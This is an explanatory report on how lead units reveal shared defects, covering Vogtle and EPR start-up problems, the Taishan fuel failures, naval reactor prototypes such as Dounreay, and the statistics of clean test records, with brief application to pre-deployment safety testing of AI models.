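In 2023, start-up tests at Vogtle 4 revealed a motor fault in one of its four pumps. According to NucNet's *Unit 4 in-service date pushed back due to fault* (2023), Southern believed this was an isolated event because Unit 3's four pumps had worked as designed. That is weak evidence, because if a shared weakness caused one pump in 16 to fail, all four pumps in a given reactor would still work 77 percent of the time. A spare pump helps whether or not the defect is shared, and World Nuclear News' *Vogtle 4 start-up moved to 2024* (2023) reported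 that Southern had one at the site and could start replacing the faulty pump at once.

Other lessons from Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia carried over only partly to Unit 4. World Nuclear News' *Revised in-service dates for Vogtle units* quotes the owner's report of a "marked improvement" in Unit 4's test results over Unit 3's. But start-up tests at Unit 3 had also revealed pipes that vibrated because builders had left out critical bracing, and the repair took months. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Unit 4 then had a similar problem, which delayed it too.

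### The order in which the EPRs started

Olkiluoto 3 in Finland was meant to lead the EPR series. Greenpeace France's *EPR un fiasco international* (2022) calls it the *tête de série*, the head of the series, in a chapter heading. Construction of Taishan 1 in southern China began about four years after that of Olkiluoto 3, but it was supplying electricity almost four years before the Finnish reactor.

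| Reactor | Construction began | First supplied the grid | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | March 2022 | Regular operation from spring 2023 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | December 2024 | Full power in December 2025 |
| Taishan 1, China | 2009 | June 2018 | Commercial operation from December 2018 |
| Taishan 2, China | 2010 | June 2019 | Commercial operation from September 2019 |

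Engineers at Flamanville and Olkiluoto therefore had to learn about operation from a plant whose construction began after theirs. Olkiluoto 3 still provided some warning, because tests before fuel loading showed that the pipe between the main cooling circuit and the pressurizer vibrated too much. By 2021 the French safety institute IRSN was reporting strong vibrations in this pipe at several EPRs.

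In October 2022, inspectors found cracks in the impellers of all four of Olkiluoto 3's main feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators. Cracks in all four suggest a shared cause. But the pumps are on the turbine side of the plant, where Olkiluoto and Flamanville have different equipment, so the finding did not automatically apply to other EPRs.

### The fuel failures at Taishan 1

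Taishan 1 stopped for its first refuelling in October 2020. *Taishan spent three days in the spotlight* (Gallier, 2021) recounts that its operators later detected more radioactive gas in the cooling water, which meant that some cladding had holes. The news became public in June 2021. China's environment ministry then estimated that about five of the core's more than 60,000 rods had damaged cladding, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The plant's design allowed for damage to 0.25 percent of the rods, or about 150.

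The operator was a joint venture in which the Chinese company CGN held 51 percent and EDF held 30 percent. CGN said radiation levels were within the permitted range and the reactor could continue to run stably. EDF agreed that the levels were below Taishan's limits, which it considered consistent with international practice. But the data also showed that the situation was changing. In a statement quoted by Power Technology, EDF said that under its own procedures in France, it would have shut the reactor down to assess the problem and stop it from getting worse.

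French plants work under a stricter rule. According to ASN, EDF must stop a reactor before the end of its cycle if radioactivity in the primary circuit passes a set threshold. EDF must also find the leaking assemblies at each shutdown and may not reload them. At Taishan the decision belonged to the joint venture, which shut the reactor down on 30 July 2021 after what CGN called full communication between Chinese and French technicians. Nobody could examine the damaged fuel while the reactor was running, so each further month of operation delayed any findings for the other EPRs.

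The ministry described the damage as normal in the production, transport and loading of fuel. On that account, Taishan had a few one-off defects of no concern to Flamanville. In November 2021 the French campaign group CRIIRAD wrote to ASN with a very different account from a whistleblower in the nuclear industry. According to CRIIRAD's *Request for clarification concerning the cladding rupture incident* (2021), the whistleblower blamed a design flaw that every EPR would share:

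- The shape of the vessel's bottom makes water enter the core unevenly.
- Water then flows sideways between the assemblies and shakes them, especially those near the edge.
- The shaking breaks the small springs that hold the rods in place, and the loose rods rub until their cladding wears through.

CRIIRAD added that this usually takes about one cycle, so leaks appear mainly in the second cycle. That matches the timing at Taishan. The group asked ASN to confirm that workers had found about 70 leaking rods in about 30 assemblies. It also asked whether Framatome's tests with a one-fifth scale model in 2007 and 2008 had already shown poor flow at the bottom of the vessel.

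The two rod counts do not necessarily conflict. The ministry estimated its figure while the reactor was running, when operators can judge the number of leaks only from the radioactivity in the water. The whistleblower's figure supposedly came from fuel that workers had unloaded and examined. Even 70 rods would be about 0.12 percent of the core, less than half the design allowance. But the allowance is meant to limit radioactivity in the water, and meeting it doesn't show whether the next core will suffer the same damage.

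ASN had announced in June that it was in contact with its Chinese counterpart. According to CRIIRAD, ASN replied in December that it had no precise information about the failures but would not let Flamanville 3 start until EDF submitted a technical file on Taishan. Taishan 1 restarted in August 2022, after more than a year out of service.

At the end of that year, in a presentation for a public debate in France, IRSN (2022) confirmed that Taishan 1's fuel assemblies had swayed from side to side. It attributed this to local variations in water speed at the bottom of the vessel and in the lower core. This supports the whistleblower's claims about flow and vibration, but not necessarily those about the number of rods or the broken springs. IRSN linked the problem to a safety improvement. The EPR's designers had eliminated a possible place for leaks by leaving out the instrument openings that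 older French reactors have in the bottom of the vessel.

Taishan had other lessons for Flamanville. The swaying also made the reactor's power fluctuate, and IRSN (2023) reviewed how EDF had allowed for that. A separate opinion, IRSN (2023), dealt with the unexpectedly fast corrosion of cladding made of M5, a zirconium alloy. The contents page of IRSN (2022), a report on EPRs around the world, also lists failed neutron detectors at Taishan.

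### What EDF changed at Flamanville 3

IRSN concluded that EDF would have to modify the flow at the bottom of Flamanville 3's vessel after the reactor's first few cycles. Until then, EDF could make the fuel more resistant. In April 2025 Nuclear Engineering International, citing the newspaper Ouest-France, reported that EDF would load reinforced fuel at the first refuelling, then due in late 2026 or early 2027. EDF called this a precaution and said Flamanville had no leaking fuel.

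This timing makes sense if vibration damage takes about a cycle to appear, because Flamanville could use its original fuel for one cycle and replace it before the stage at which Taishan's had failed. EDF had this option only because Flamanville 3 was about 12 years late. If it had started on schedule, the problem would have appeared there first.

Flamanville 3 first reached full power on 14 December 2025, according to EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025). Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) reported that it would shut down on 26 September 2026 for nearly a year, while workers replace the lid of the reactor vessel and carry out thousands of other operations. On that schedule, the reactor will not run with reinforced fuel before the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 there is no evidence from Flamanville of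 whether the fuel solves the problem.

A long delay can age a new plant. ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2026-00003 du 15 janvier 2026* (2026) reviews EDF's plan to replace electrical relays that are approved for only 13 years and are nearing that limit, although the reactor had barely begun to operate. The new relays come from a different manufacturer and should last 40 years. They will go into all four redundant electrical systems, so a hidden fault in the new type could disable all four. EDF will therefore wait four weeks after finishing one system before starting the next, so that the first set of relays acts as a lead unit for the others and latent defects have time to show.

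ASNR has also checked whether EDF learns from its own start-up and from EPRs abroad. It considers that EDF is learning adequately from the first months of operation at Flamanville.

### A leak at Civaux in 1998

France's previous reactor series, the N4, had its first serious unexpected problem much sooner. On 12 May 1998, less than five months after Civaux 1 first supplied the grid, a pipe cracked in the system that cools the reactor after shutdown. About 30 cubic metres of water an hour escaped into the containment building. Hot and cold water met near a bend in the pipe, and the rapid temperature changes had fatigued the metal.

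The N4 series had only four reactors. EDF examined the two at Chooz, which had started before Civaux 1, and found cracks in the same part of the system. It then replaced the pipework, using a different layout. Inspections of older French reactors revealed milder cracking in similar places.

Chooz B1 had been supplying the grid since August 1996 and was the N4 fleet leader by date, but a younger plant failed first, as with the pump at Sanmen 2. This kind of fatigue depends on how long the cooling system runs with a large temperature difference between the two streams, and a reactor that has just started up may spend many hours in that condition.

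EDF could fix the N4 flaw fairly quickly because it was in ordinary pipework. Taishan's problem began with the shape of the reactor vessel, and engineers can't simply cut out a vessel and replace it.

### Ordering the next plants before the first has run

Westinghouse has chosen Vogtle 4, exactly as built, as the standard for new AP1000s. Its interim chief executive says in NucNet's *Westinghouse sets Vogtle-4 as AP1000 reactor benchmark* (2026) that this avoids the technology risk of a "never built design". The company wants ten new AP1000s under construction by 2030, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves Westinghouse exemption request for AP1000 DC*. By then Sanmen 1 will have run for almost 12 years, a far longer lead than any EPR owner had. The lead is shorter for changes that Westinghouse first made at Vogtle, whose two units entered service in 2023 and 2024. A flaw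 in one of those changes might not appear until all ten plants have it.

Critics of France's plans for new reactors wanted EDF to operate Flamanville 3 before anyone ordered more. GSIEN, a group of scientists sceptical of the nuclear industry, featured an appeal against a new nuclear program by more than 1,000 scientists in its bulletin, *Gazette 301* (2023). The EPR's history supports the critics' point about timing. When Taishan 1's fuel began to leak, Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3 already had their reactor vessels in place, and EDF was building two more EPRs at Hinkley Point in England. EDF still had time to change the fuel at Flamanville, but it was too late to change the vessel.

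Waiting for results from the first unit also risks losing construction skills. UARGA's *Les cinq maux de l'EPR*, a letter critical of how EDF managed the project, blames many of Flamanville's troubles on the long gap after the N4 series, when French engineers started no new plants and their skills disappeared. It adds that the N4's ten-year construction time was already a sign of lost expertise, which nobody heeded. If EDF had waited for several years of results from Flamanville 3, it might have had to train another generation of builders. Overlapping construction keeps those skills in use and is a reasonable risk for replaceable parts. It offers little protection against defects in the vessel and other permanent parts, so designers need good evidence about these before they order the second set.

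EDF's next design, the EPR2, is a simplified EPR. EDF applied in 2023 to build the first two at Penly in Normandy. ASNR finds the design more advanced than Flamanville's was at the same stage, which should reduce the number of changes during construction. The regulator also wants to oversee the manufacture of pressure equipment earlier. According to ASNR, by early 2026 it had reviewed the designs of the main components for the first reactors, and manufacturers could start making them. Flamanville 3 had not yet finished its first cycle. EDF had still not made its final investment decision in October, but *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (Deye, 2026) expected it by the end of the year.

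In Canada, Ontario Power Generation is building one small reactor at Darlington, a BWRX-300, ahead of three planned copies. Work began in 2025, and the company expects to finish the first unit around 2030. Crews on the later units can learn from its construction and perhaps from its start-up tests. The company would have to leave a much longer gap between the first unit and the others to learn from a fault like Taishan's, which appeared after about two years of commercial operation.

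## What did naval reactor prototypes on land find before submarines did?

A submarine crew far from port depends on its reactor for propulsion and power and has little room or equipment for major repairs, whereas a power company can shut down a reactor with a suspected fault and buy electricity elsewhere. Replacing a worn or damaged core takes years. HMS Vanguard, a British submarine armed with nuclear missiles, spent 35 months in dock for its first refuelling and overhaul, according to Submarine Family's *HMS Vanguard departs Plymouth*. Every boat of a class has the same core design, so a shared defect could keep several in dock at once. Britain has only four missile submarines and has promised to keep at least one on patrol at all times.

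The United States and Britain built submarine reactors on land and ran them ahead of those in the boats. There, engineers could fit extra instruments, stop the reactor when they wanted, and try repairs without risking a submarine's crew.

### Nautilus and Seawolf

The first of these plants, S1W, stood in the Idaho desert. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US program, wanted it to match the plant of the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, as closely as possible. Its builders fitted the reactor and machinery into a section of submarine hull instead of spreading them across a laboratory floor. They also put the reactor compartment in a tank of water to study how the sea would affect the radiation shielding.

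S1W started up in March 1953. In June, Rickover extended a planned 48-hour run at full power to about 100 hours, long enough to cross the Atlantic. After some 60 hours, carbon dust began to interfere with the electrical generators and the nuclear instruments became erratic. Then a condenser tube failed. Most of these were ordinary machinery problems, but they would have been much more serious in mid-ocean.

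Nautilus's reactor started in December 1954, only 21 months after S1W. That left its builders time to correct details but not to change the basic design. They also learned nothing from S1W about the shipyard's workmanship. In September 1954 a steam pipe burst in Nautilus during a dockside test because workers had installed the wrong kind of pipe.

The S1G plant at West Milton, New York, used liquid sodium to carry heat from the core, which allowed hotter steam than a water-cooled reactor could produce. But sodium reacts violently with water, so even a small leak in the steam equipment is a serious problem. S1G first ran in 1955, the year the Navy launched USS Seawolf, which had a reactor of the same type. Leaks appeared in Seawolf's steam plant during dockside tests in 1956. Rickover decided that November to replace its reactor with a water-cooled one, because experience with the two plants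 had persuaded him that sodium systems were too complex and took too long to repair. The Navy had already built one sodium-cooled submarine by then, but it built no more.

### Running a core ahead at Dounreay

Britain bought an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine and then developed its own, the PWR1. From 1965 Britain ran a copy of the PWR1 at Dounreay in northern Scotland, on a site now called the Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment. Three nuclear experts, Robin Grimes, Sue Ion and Andrew Sherry, reviewed the site's work in 2014. Their report, with many passages removed for secrecy, accompanies the Ministry of Defence's *Request for Information under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) 2000* (2017).

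The PWR1 plant reproduced a submarine's whole reactor compartment and drive machinery. Its successor, the Shore Test Facility, had a representative PWR2 pressure vessel and core, but the surrounding machinery did not match a submarine's, partly because the designers thought they understood that machinery well. The panel considered the facility a test rig for the core rather than a prototype of the whole plant. The facility was useful even before it ran, because building it led engineers to change the PWR2 design.

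| Design | Land plant first ran | First submarine | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1W | March 1953 | Nautilus, reactor started December 1954 | 21 months |
| S1G | 1955 | Seawolf, reactor started 1956 | 1 year |
| PWR1 | 1965 | Valiant, commissioned 1966 | 1 year |
| PWR2, first core | 1987 | Vanguard, in service 1993 | 6 years |
| PWR2, Core H | 2002 | Vanguard, left refit January 2005 | Under 3 years |

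A prototype's lead of a year or two was more useful in the 1950s, when Nautilus needed a new core after about two years, than it was for Core H, which was supposed to last for the rest of a submarine's life. The navy fitted Core H to all four Vanguard-class boats between 2002 and 2012, according to *The UK's Naval Nuclear Reactors*, an article from the defence research institute RUSI, and the newer Astute class has used it from the start. The government told Parliament that fitting the new core for the first time was one reason for delays to Vanguard's refit (Hansard, 2004).

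The land reactor had to gain most of its lead by using up its core faster. Its target was to use up more of its core than the oldest submarine would by the end of its service. The figures are secret, but suppose the land reactor used its core twice as fast as Vanguard did. Ten years of running, from 2002 to 2012, would then equal 20 years at sea, which Vanguard would not reach until about 2025.

### The cladding breach of 2012

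In January 2012, operators at Vulcan detected low levels of radioactivity in the reactor's cooling water. They shut the reactor down, investigated, and restarted it in November with the regulator's agreement. In *Nuclear submarines*, his statement to Parliament of 6 March 2014, defence secretary Philip Hammond attributed the radioactivity to a microscopic breach in the metal cladding around one fuel element. He said the breach could have resulted from the reactor's age, its intense use, or chance.

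Each cause would mean something different for the submarines. If the cladding had failed from age, the same failure would be likely in the submarines once their cores had been used as much. If running at high power had caused it, the submarines might never have the problem, because their crews ran the reactors more gently. In Hansard (2014), Hammond compared the test reactor to an engine running flat out on a test bed, which could fail in ways that a car driven normally might not. If the breach came from a chance flaw in one element, a new core could also have a flaw, so replacing an old one would offer little protection.

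One breach in one core could not show whether other cores had the same problem. Nobody had detected a breach in a submarine, where crews test the cooling water every day. Engineers re-examined the cores then under construction. To inspect the damaged core, they would have to shut down the reactor and let it cool for about three years. Hammond had to choose between stopping the reactor early to get the answer sooner and running it until 2015 as planned to learn how the core behaved with more use.

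The reactor kept running, with the panel's strong support. Dounreay was a much safer place than the sea for engineers to investigate whether a submarine with a breach could stay in service. They also developed a new technique for locating the breach, which the panel thought would have been far more difficult aboard a submarine. Dunne (2015) announced in *Defence Minister Philip Dunne talks about the shut down of the Vulcan* that the reactor had stopped for the last time on 21 July 2015.

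### Refuelling HMS Vanguard

Hammond decided to refuel Vanguard before the cause was known. It was the oldest of the missile submarines, had used the most of its core, and was due in dock in late 2015 for about three and a half years. Refuelling it during that visit, with a core built for an Astute-class boat, would cost an estimated £120 million. Another £150 million or so would preserve the equipment and skills to refuel the next oldest, HMS Victorious, if necessary. Hammond said the patrols could be disrupted if Vanguard left dock with its old core and then had to make an unplanned return for a new one. He insisted that safety was not the reason for his decision.

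The work took far longer than planned. Vanguard left Devonport after seven and a half years, according to BBC News' *Nuclear submarine leaves port after refit delay*. Tringham, in *HMS Vanguard returns to service*, reports a significantly higher cost and blames technical problems and the Covid-19 pandemic. Refuelling was only part of the refit, so the warning from Dounreay can't account for the whole delay. But engineers had designed Core H never to need replacing, and Vanguard was the first submarine to have one replaced.

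In November 2018 the government announced that Victorious did not need refuelling. Its short statement in Hansard (2018) refers to an "evidence-based assessment" but doesn't give the evidence, and neither the statement nor the published version of the panel's report gives the cause of the breach. The decision suggests that officials no longer expected the breach to recur during the submarines' remaining service. That makes Vanguard's new core look less necessary in hindsight, although Victorious had a younger core and could safely have been treated differently. In 2014, the government had to weigh the known cost of refuelling against an unknown chance of losing one of four boats at a bad moment.

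### Two years before the public heard

Parliament learned of the breach 26 months after operators detected it. Labour's defence spokesman, Vernon Coaker, said the public should have been told about even a small fault in a nuclear reactor. Hammond replied that the event rated zero on the international scale, so no rule required him to announce it. He said the ministry had informed the military nuclear regulator and, in October 2012, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA).

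SEPA confirmed to BBC News that the ministry had asked it to restrict the information to people who needed it (*Scottish government 'not told' about Dounreay radiation problem*). Scottish ministers heard about the problem only shortly before Hammond's statement. According to The Courier, the ministry later told the Scottish government that it had no power to stop SEPA from informing ministers.

Hammond also told MPs that there had been "no measurable change in the radiation discharge" from the site. The Sunday Herald then found that emissions of radioactive noble gases had risen from 0.19 gigabecquerels in 2011 to 2.16 in 2012, or from under 4 percent of the legal limit to 43 percent. The ministry answered that these were planned releases from sampling the cooling water, not a leak. Hammond's assurance had been wrong, and five days after he gave it, a correction in Hansard's *Nuclear Submarines*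 (2014) changed his words to "alpha-emitting particulate discharge", which does not include those gases.

The secrecy probably did little to delay the warning to the submarine fleet, since the reactor's designers and operators knew about the breach from the start. It mainly damaged public trust and outside scrutiny. Hammond said "quite a small circle" of experts had discussed the breach. The 2014 panel thought the naval program's technical groups were too closed, had too few independent members, and needed new people who would challenge them.

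### Why Britain did not prototype PWR3

In November 2011, about two months before the breach, the government had confirmed that prototype testing at Vulcan would end. The next missile submarines, now called the Dreadnought class, would use a new reactor, the PWR3, without Britain running a prototype on land first. After the breach, MPs asked whether that was still wise, and Hammond commissioned the panel's review.

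The panel upheld the decision, mainly because a prototype would have come too late. Designers began work on PWR3 in 2006 and settled some of its main features only years later. A land reactor would have started several years behind the first submarine, and building it would have taken parts and staff from that submarine. It would have cost nearly £1 billion to build, plus the cost of running and dismantling it. For comparison, Vulcan cost about £30 million a year to operate.

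Rolls-Royce, which designs the reactors, proposed testing the parts separately and combining the results in a computer model of the whole plant. In test rigs without nuclear fuel, engineers can push a component until it fails, which no regulator would allow in a live reactor such as a prototype. A land prototype needs the same proof of safety as a submarine reactor before it may start, so it can't supply that proof. It mostly helps to show whether the plant will remain available for years.

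This case has weak points, and the panel itself raised several of them. A model can give "false confidence" if its assumptions are wrong, and it can't reveal a physical effect that nobody included. Separate rigs may miss problems that arise when parts work together, and they rarely reproduce the conditions inside a reactor. Some would have to run for very long periods to reveal defects that develop slowly, but the ministry had funded the test program only up to the decision to build the submarines.

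Two of the official arguments are also hard to reconcile. Hammond said the breach had no bearing on PWR3 because the new reactor was "based on a completely different design". The panel was reassured partly because each component was derived from one already used in PWR2, with largely known performance. Both can be true of different parts of the plant, but the unexplained breach is relevant to any part of PWR3 that resembles PWR2, and the years of PWR2 experience are less useful for the parts that differ.

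The naval program had listed the breach as a known risk, and civil plants routinely deal with leaking fuel. The breach still surprised the program, and Rolls-Royce had to postpone other work to investigate. The panel blamed a "culture of optimism". It told the ministry to choose between testing a design very thoroughly and keeping enough spare time and capacity to cope when something went wrong. It was concerned that cost-cutting was removing the spare capacity while the program was also losing the prototype.

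These costs are easier to calculate than the benefits. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* makes this point about civil prototypes, whose parts and labour have a price, unlike the problems they might prevent. The panel's conclusion is persuasive on timing, since a lead reactor that starts after the others cannot reveal shared defects first. The argument from modelling is weaker, because Britain had operated about 80 naval cores by 2014 and was still unprepared for the breach in Core H.

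Fallon (2015), Hammond's successor, accepted the panel's findings and ordered a review of whether the program had the skills and facilities to manage without a prototype. The decision to do without one has stood since then. The first PWR3 to build up years of use will be in the first Dreadnought-class submarine, with a crew aboard. A version of the reactor will also power the attack submarines that Britain and Australia are developing together, so more boats now depend on it than when Britain made the decision.

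Vulcan is unlikely to reopen as a test site. The government said in UK Parliament's *Defence Update* (2021) that it would need the site's fuel-handling facilities for longer than planned but remained committed to decommissioning. Inspectors were still overseeing the site in mid-2025, according to the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator's *Vulcan Naval Reactor Test Establishment DNSR Quarterly Report* (2025).

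### What the US Navy still runs on land

The United States still operates one land prototype, at the Kesselring site in West Milton, where S1G once ran. In its *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the Department of Energy requests $92 million to operate and maintain the prototype. Engineers use it to test materials, components and new designs under real operating conditions, and the Navy trains reactor operators there. Workers have removed the fuel from a second prototype at the site. Admiral William Houston told senators in May that training at the working reactor had recently resumed and that workers would finish dismantling S1W that year (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2025).

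The Navy also learns from used fuel. Engineers at a laboratory in Idaho examine it and compare its condition with their models' predictions. Houston warned that without these examinations, the Navy might have to restrict its ships when problems arise. The examinations show how fuel held up under real conditions at sea, which a land reactor can only imitate, but the results arrive very late when a core is designed to last as long as its ship.

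The Columbia class, the next US missile submarines, will have such cores. The Navy is testing the first boat's electric drive on land in Philadelphia, and the Kesselring reactor's core uses technology developed for the class. By May 2025, manufacturers were building the cores for the second and third boats, although the first boat had not yet gone to sea.

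## How many lead units does it take to find a defect?

Britain used a single reactor on land to learn how Core H ages. The US Air Force had a larger lead group for the TF34, the engine of its A-10 attack aircraft. According to GAO, the group had 12 engines in six aircraft. Twelve units are plenty to find some defects but almost useless for finding others, and we can work out which with simple probability.

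At a given age, a generic defect may be visible in only some of the units. Let p be the share in which engineers could see it. One unit picked at random then looks sound with probability 1 − p. If the units are independent, n of them all look sound with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one reveals the defect is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The first pickle-fork inspections found cracks in 5 percent of the Boeing 737NGs checked. At that rate, an airline that checked 12 similar aircraft would have had a 46 percent chance of finding any cracks. It would have needed to check 59 for a 95 percent chance.

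### What a clean record rules out

When all n units look sound, the defect may still be fairly common. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and say with 95 percent confidence that p is no higher than 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Keyhole surgery was growing quickly at the time, and some surgeons were reporting no deaths or even no complications. After 60 operations without a death, the true risk could still be 5 percent, or far lower.

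| Trials, all clean | Highest plausible defect rate | Chance of catching a defect that shows in 1% of trials | Chance of catching one that shows in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The million trials might be conversations with an AI model. Even a very low failure rate matters if enough people use the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. At a rate of 3 in a million, a billion conversations would produce 3,000 failures.

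Testers need more trials if some of them fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many for control programs trained by trial and error. To show with 90 percent confidence that a program fails less than 5 percent of the time, testers need 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, and 105 if two fail.

The number of trials needed also rises steeply as the harm becomes rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is safe. The regulator should require 915 clean tests for a harm that occurs in 1 percent of trials, 9,204 for one that occurs in 0.1 percent, and 92,097 for one that occurs in 0.01 percent. Evaluators can comfortably run 915 tests under existing practice, but not 92,097.

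The rule of three applies only when no failures have been observed. Tests of AI agents usually reveal some failures, which the developer can fix, but there may be other kinds that nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate of 1953 approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 sessions produce five kinds of failure once each, the next session has about a 0.5 percent chance of producing a new kind.

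If developers check this figure after every session and stop as soon as it looks good, an ordinary confidence limit is no longer valid, because repeated checking makes a lucky result more likely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that remains valid no matter when the developer stops. On records of real coding sessions, this limit was tighter than limits based on the Good–Turing estimate. The basic method assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks users will bring. The method can also correct for a difference between the two, but only if that difference is known.

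### Missed defects and similar trials

Inspectors don't notice every defect. If they notice a fraction d of those they could see, p in the formulas becomes p × d. If d is one half, 300 clean inspections rule out only defect rates above 2 percent, rather than above 1 percent.

For cracks in airliners, d is the product of three probabilities, according to Goranson (1997), in *Fatigue issues in aircraft maintenance and repairs*. These are the probabilities that the airline inspects an aircraft that has a crack, that the inspector then examines the right part of it, and that the inspector then sees the crack. Goranson, a Boeing engineer, worked backwards from cracks that airlines had found to the earlier inspections that must have missed them. There were usually 20 to 50 misses for every find, so a single inspection had only about a 2 to 5 percent chance of finding a crack that was already long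 enough to detect.

Repeated inspections partly make up for the low chance of finding a crack in any one inspection. If that chance is 5 percent, four inspections of one cracked aircraft have a 19 percent chance of finding the crack. If five aircraft have the same crack and each is inspected four times, the chance of finding at least one rises to 64 percent. Boeing calculates this chance for the whole fleet because one discovery is enough to prompt inspections of the other aircraft, though it has to come before the longest crack becomes dangerous.

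But repetition helps only if the later inspections could find what the earlier ones missed. Davidson's *Rationale for Structural Inspections* considers parts that have an average of one crack each, in random places. If inspectors can't reach a quarter of the structure, only 78 percent of the parts that pass will be free of cracks, even with a perfect instrument. Inspecting them again with the same instrument won't improve that figure.

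Lead units that operate under the same conditions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The two engines of an A-10 fly the same missions, in the same weather, with the same pilot. If a defect depends entirely on those conditions, 12 lead engines count as only six trials, and finding no defects rules out only defect rates above 39 percent, rather than those above 22 percent. Counting parts within one airframe as separate trials has the same problem. In Goranson's example, each aircraft has six identical lap joints with 380 equally critical rivet holes in each, or 2,280 holes in total, but his method assumes that aircraft differ from one another more than the joints within one aircraft do.

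Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the actual number by 1 + (c − 1)r, where c is the number of trials in each group of similar trials and r is their correlation, from 0 for unrelated trials to 1 for identical ones. Suppose 10,000 people each have 100 conversations with a new AI model, and r is 0.1. The million conversations are then equivalent to about 92,000 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 3 to about 33 in a million.

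### How much do lives vary?

So far p has been a fixed number, but for a defect that wears a part out, p grows with use. The Weibull formula for this growth is p = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β], where t is the unit's age, α is the age by which 63 percent of units have failed, and β is the shape number, which is higher when units fail at more similar ages. If α is 10,000 hours, the first 1 percent of units fail by about 4,600 hours when β is 6, 2,200 hours when it is 3, and 100 hours when it is 1.

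A bigger fleet is also more likely to contain a very weak unit. The typical age at the first failure among N units is α divided by N^(1/β). With α still at 10,000 hours, a fleet of 600 would typically have its first failure at about 3,400 hours if β is 6, and at about 1,200 hours if β is 3.

Engineers get β from past tests of similar structures. For *Evaluation of Structural Reliability Analysis Procedures as Applied to a Fighter Aircraft* (1973), Impellizzeri, Siegel and McGinnis collected 1,060 tests of aluminium structures under the varied loads of flight, 243 of them on whole airframes or large components. They calculated a β of 5.27. The Weibull curve fitted their data better than the main alternative, the log-normal curve.

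Some engineers also preferred the Weibull curve on physical grounds, because the risk of failure from wear keeps rising under it but eventually falls under the log-normal curve. Impellizzeri and colleagues did not find this decisive, because the risk starts to fall only at ages that almost no part reaches.

The lives of steel parts vary more than those of aluminium parts. Lincoln gives a β of 4 to 6 for aluminium structures and 2 to 3 for high-strength steel. Goranson reports that Boeing's design values run from 4 for aluminium down to 2.2 for high-strength steel. Engineers still use similar numbers. According to *On the Development of Statistical Knock-Down Factors for WFD Assessment*, 99 percent of aluminium parts should reach 32 percent of a typical life, and 99 percent of parts made from the strongest steels should reach 12 percent. These figures match β values of 4 and 2.2.

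### One test article, several lifetimes

These shape numbers are why engineers divide a tested life by a scatter factor, S. Suppose one test article survives to age T, and engineers allow aircraft in service to reach T/S. They want to be 90 percent confident that 99.9 percent of the aircraft will last that long.

They don't know α, so they assume a pessimistic value, at which the test article would have had only a 10 percent chance of surviving:

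exp[−(T/α)^β] = 0.1, so (T/α)^β = 2.303

For 99.9 percent of the fleet to reach T/S,

exp[−(T/(Sα))^β] = 0.999, so (T/(Sα))^β = 0.0010005

Dividing the first result by the second removes both T and α:

S^β ≈ 2,300

The scatter factor is therefore about 3.6 when β is 6, and about 13 when β is 3. Lincoln's published factors are almost the same, at 3.5 for aluminium and 13 for high-strength steel. The Air Force's usual factor of four meets this standard only if β is at least 5.6. At the lower end of Lincoln's range for aluminium, where β is 4, the factor would have to be almost 7.

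The number 2,300 is also roughly how many articles would each have to survive one service lifetime to give the same assurance as a single article that survives 3.6 lifetimes, if β is 6. This is the main reason for running a lead unit far ahead, but it depends on knowing β.

The Air Force used a factor of four for the F-111 bomber, although high-strength steel carried the loads where its wings pivoted. A test article completed 16,000 hours under loads more severe than expected in service, and the Air Force accepted this as proof of a 6,000-hour life. At a factor of four, the test was therefore equivalent to about 24,000 hours of ordinary service. A factor of 13 would have reduced the approved life to about 1,850 hours.

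Even that would not have prevented the crash of December 1969, when an F-111 lost a wing after about 100 flight hours. The wing's pivot fitting had cracked during manufacture, and the factory's inspectors had missed it. To find other one-off defects, the Air Force loaded every F-111 to its design limit at −40 °C, a temperature at which cracked steel breaks more easily. Lincoln reports 11 major failures in these tests, any of which could have led to a crash.

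Testing more articles reduces the scatter factor surprisingly little. A presentation by the Joint Advanced Materials and Structures Center of Excellence, a US research centre, gives factors for a less demanding standard of reliability:

| Articles tested | Metal (β = 4) | Composite (β = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 13.56 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 9.14 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 7.63 |

Using fifteen metal articles reduces the factor by only 16 percent. Changing from metal to composite multiplies it by more than six, because composite has much more scatter.

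Neulieb (1977), in *Estimating Times to Early Failures Using Sample Data*, found the same for articles tested until they break. Extra tests hardly change the scatter factor, but they make the estimate of α more reliable. In his example, engineers who estimate the probability of an early failure from one test have a 47 percent chance of being within a factor of two of the true value. A second test raises that chance to 65 percent.

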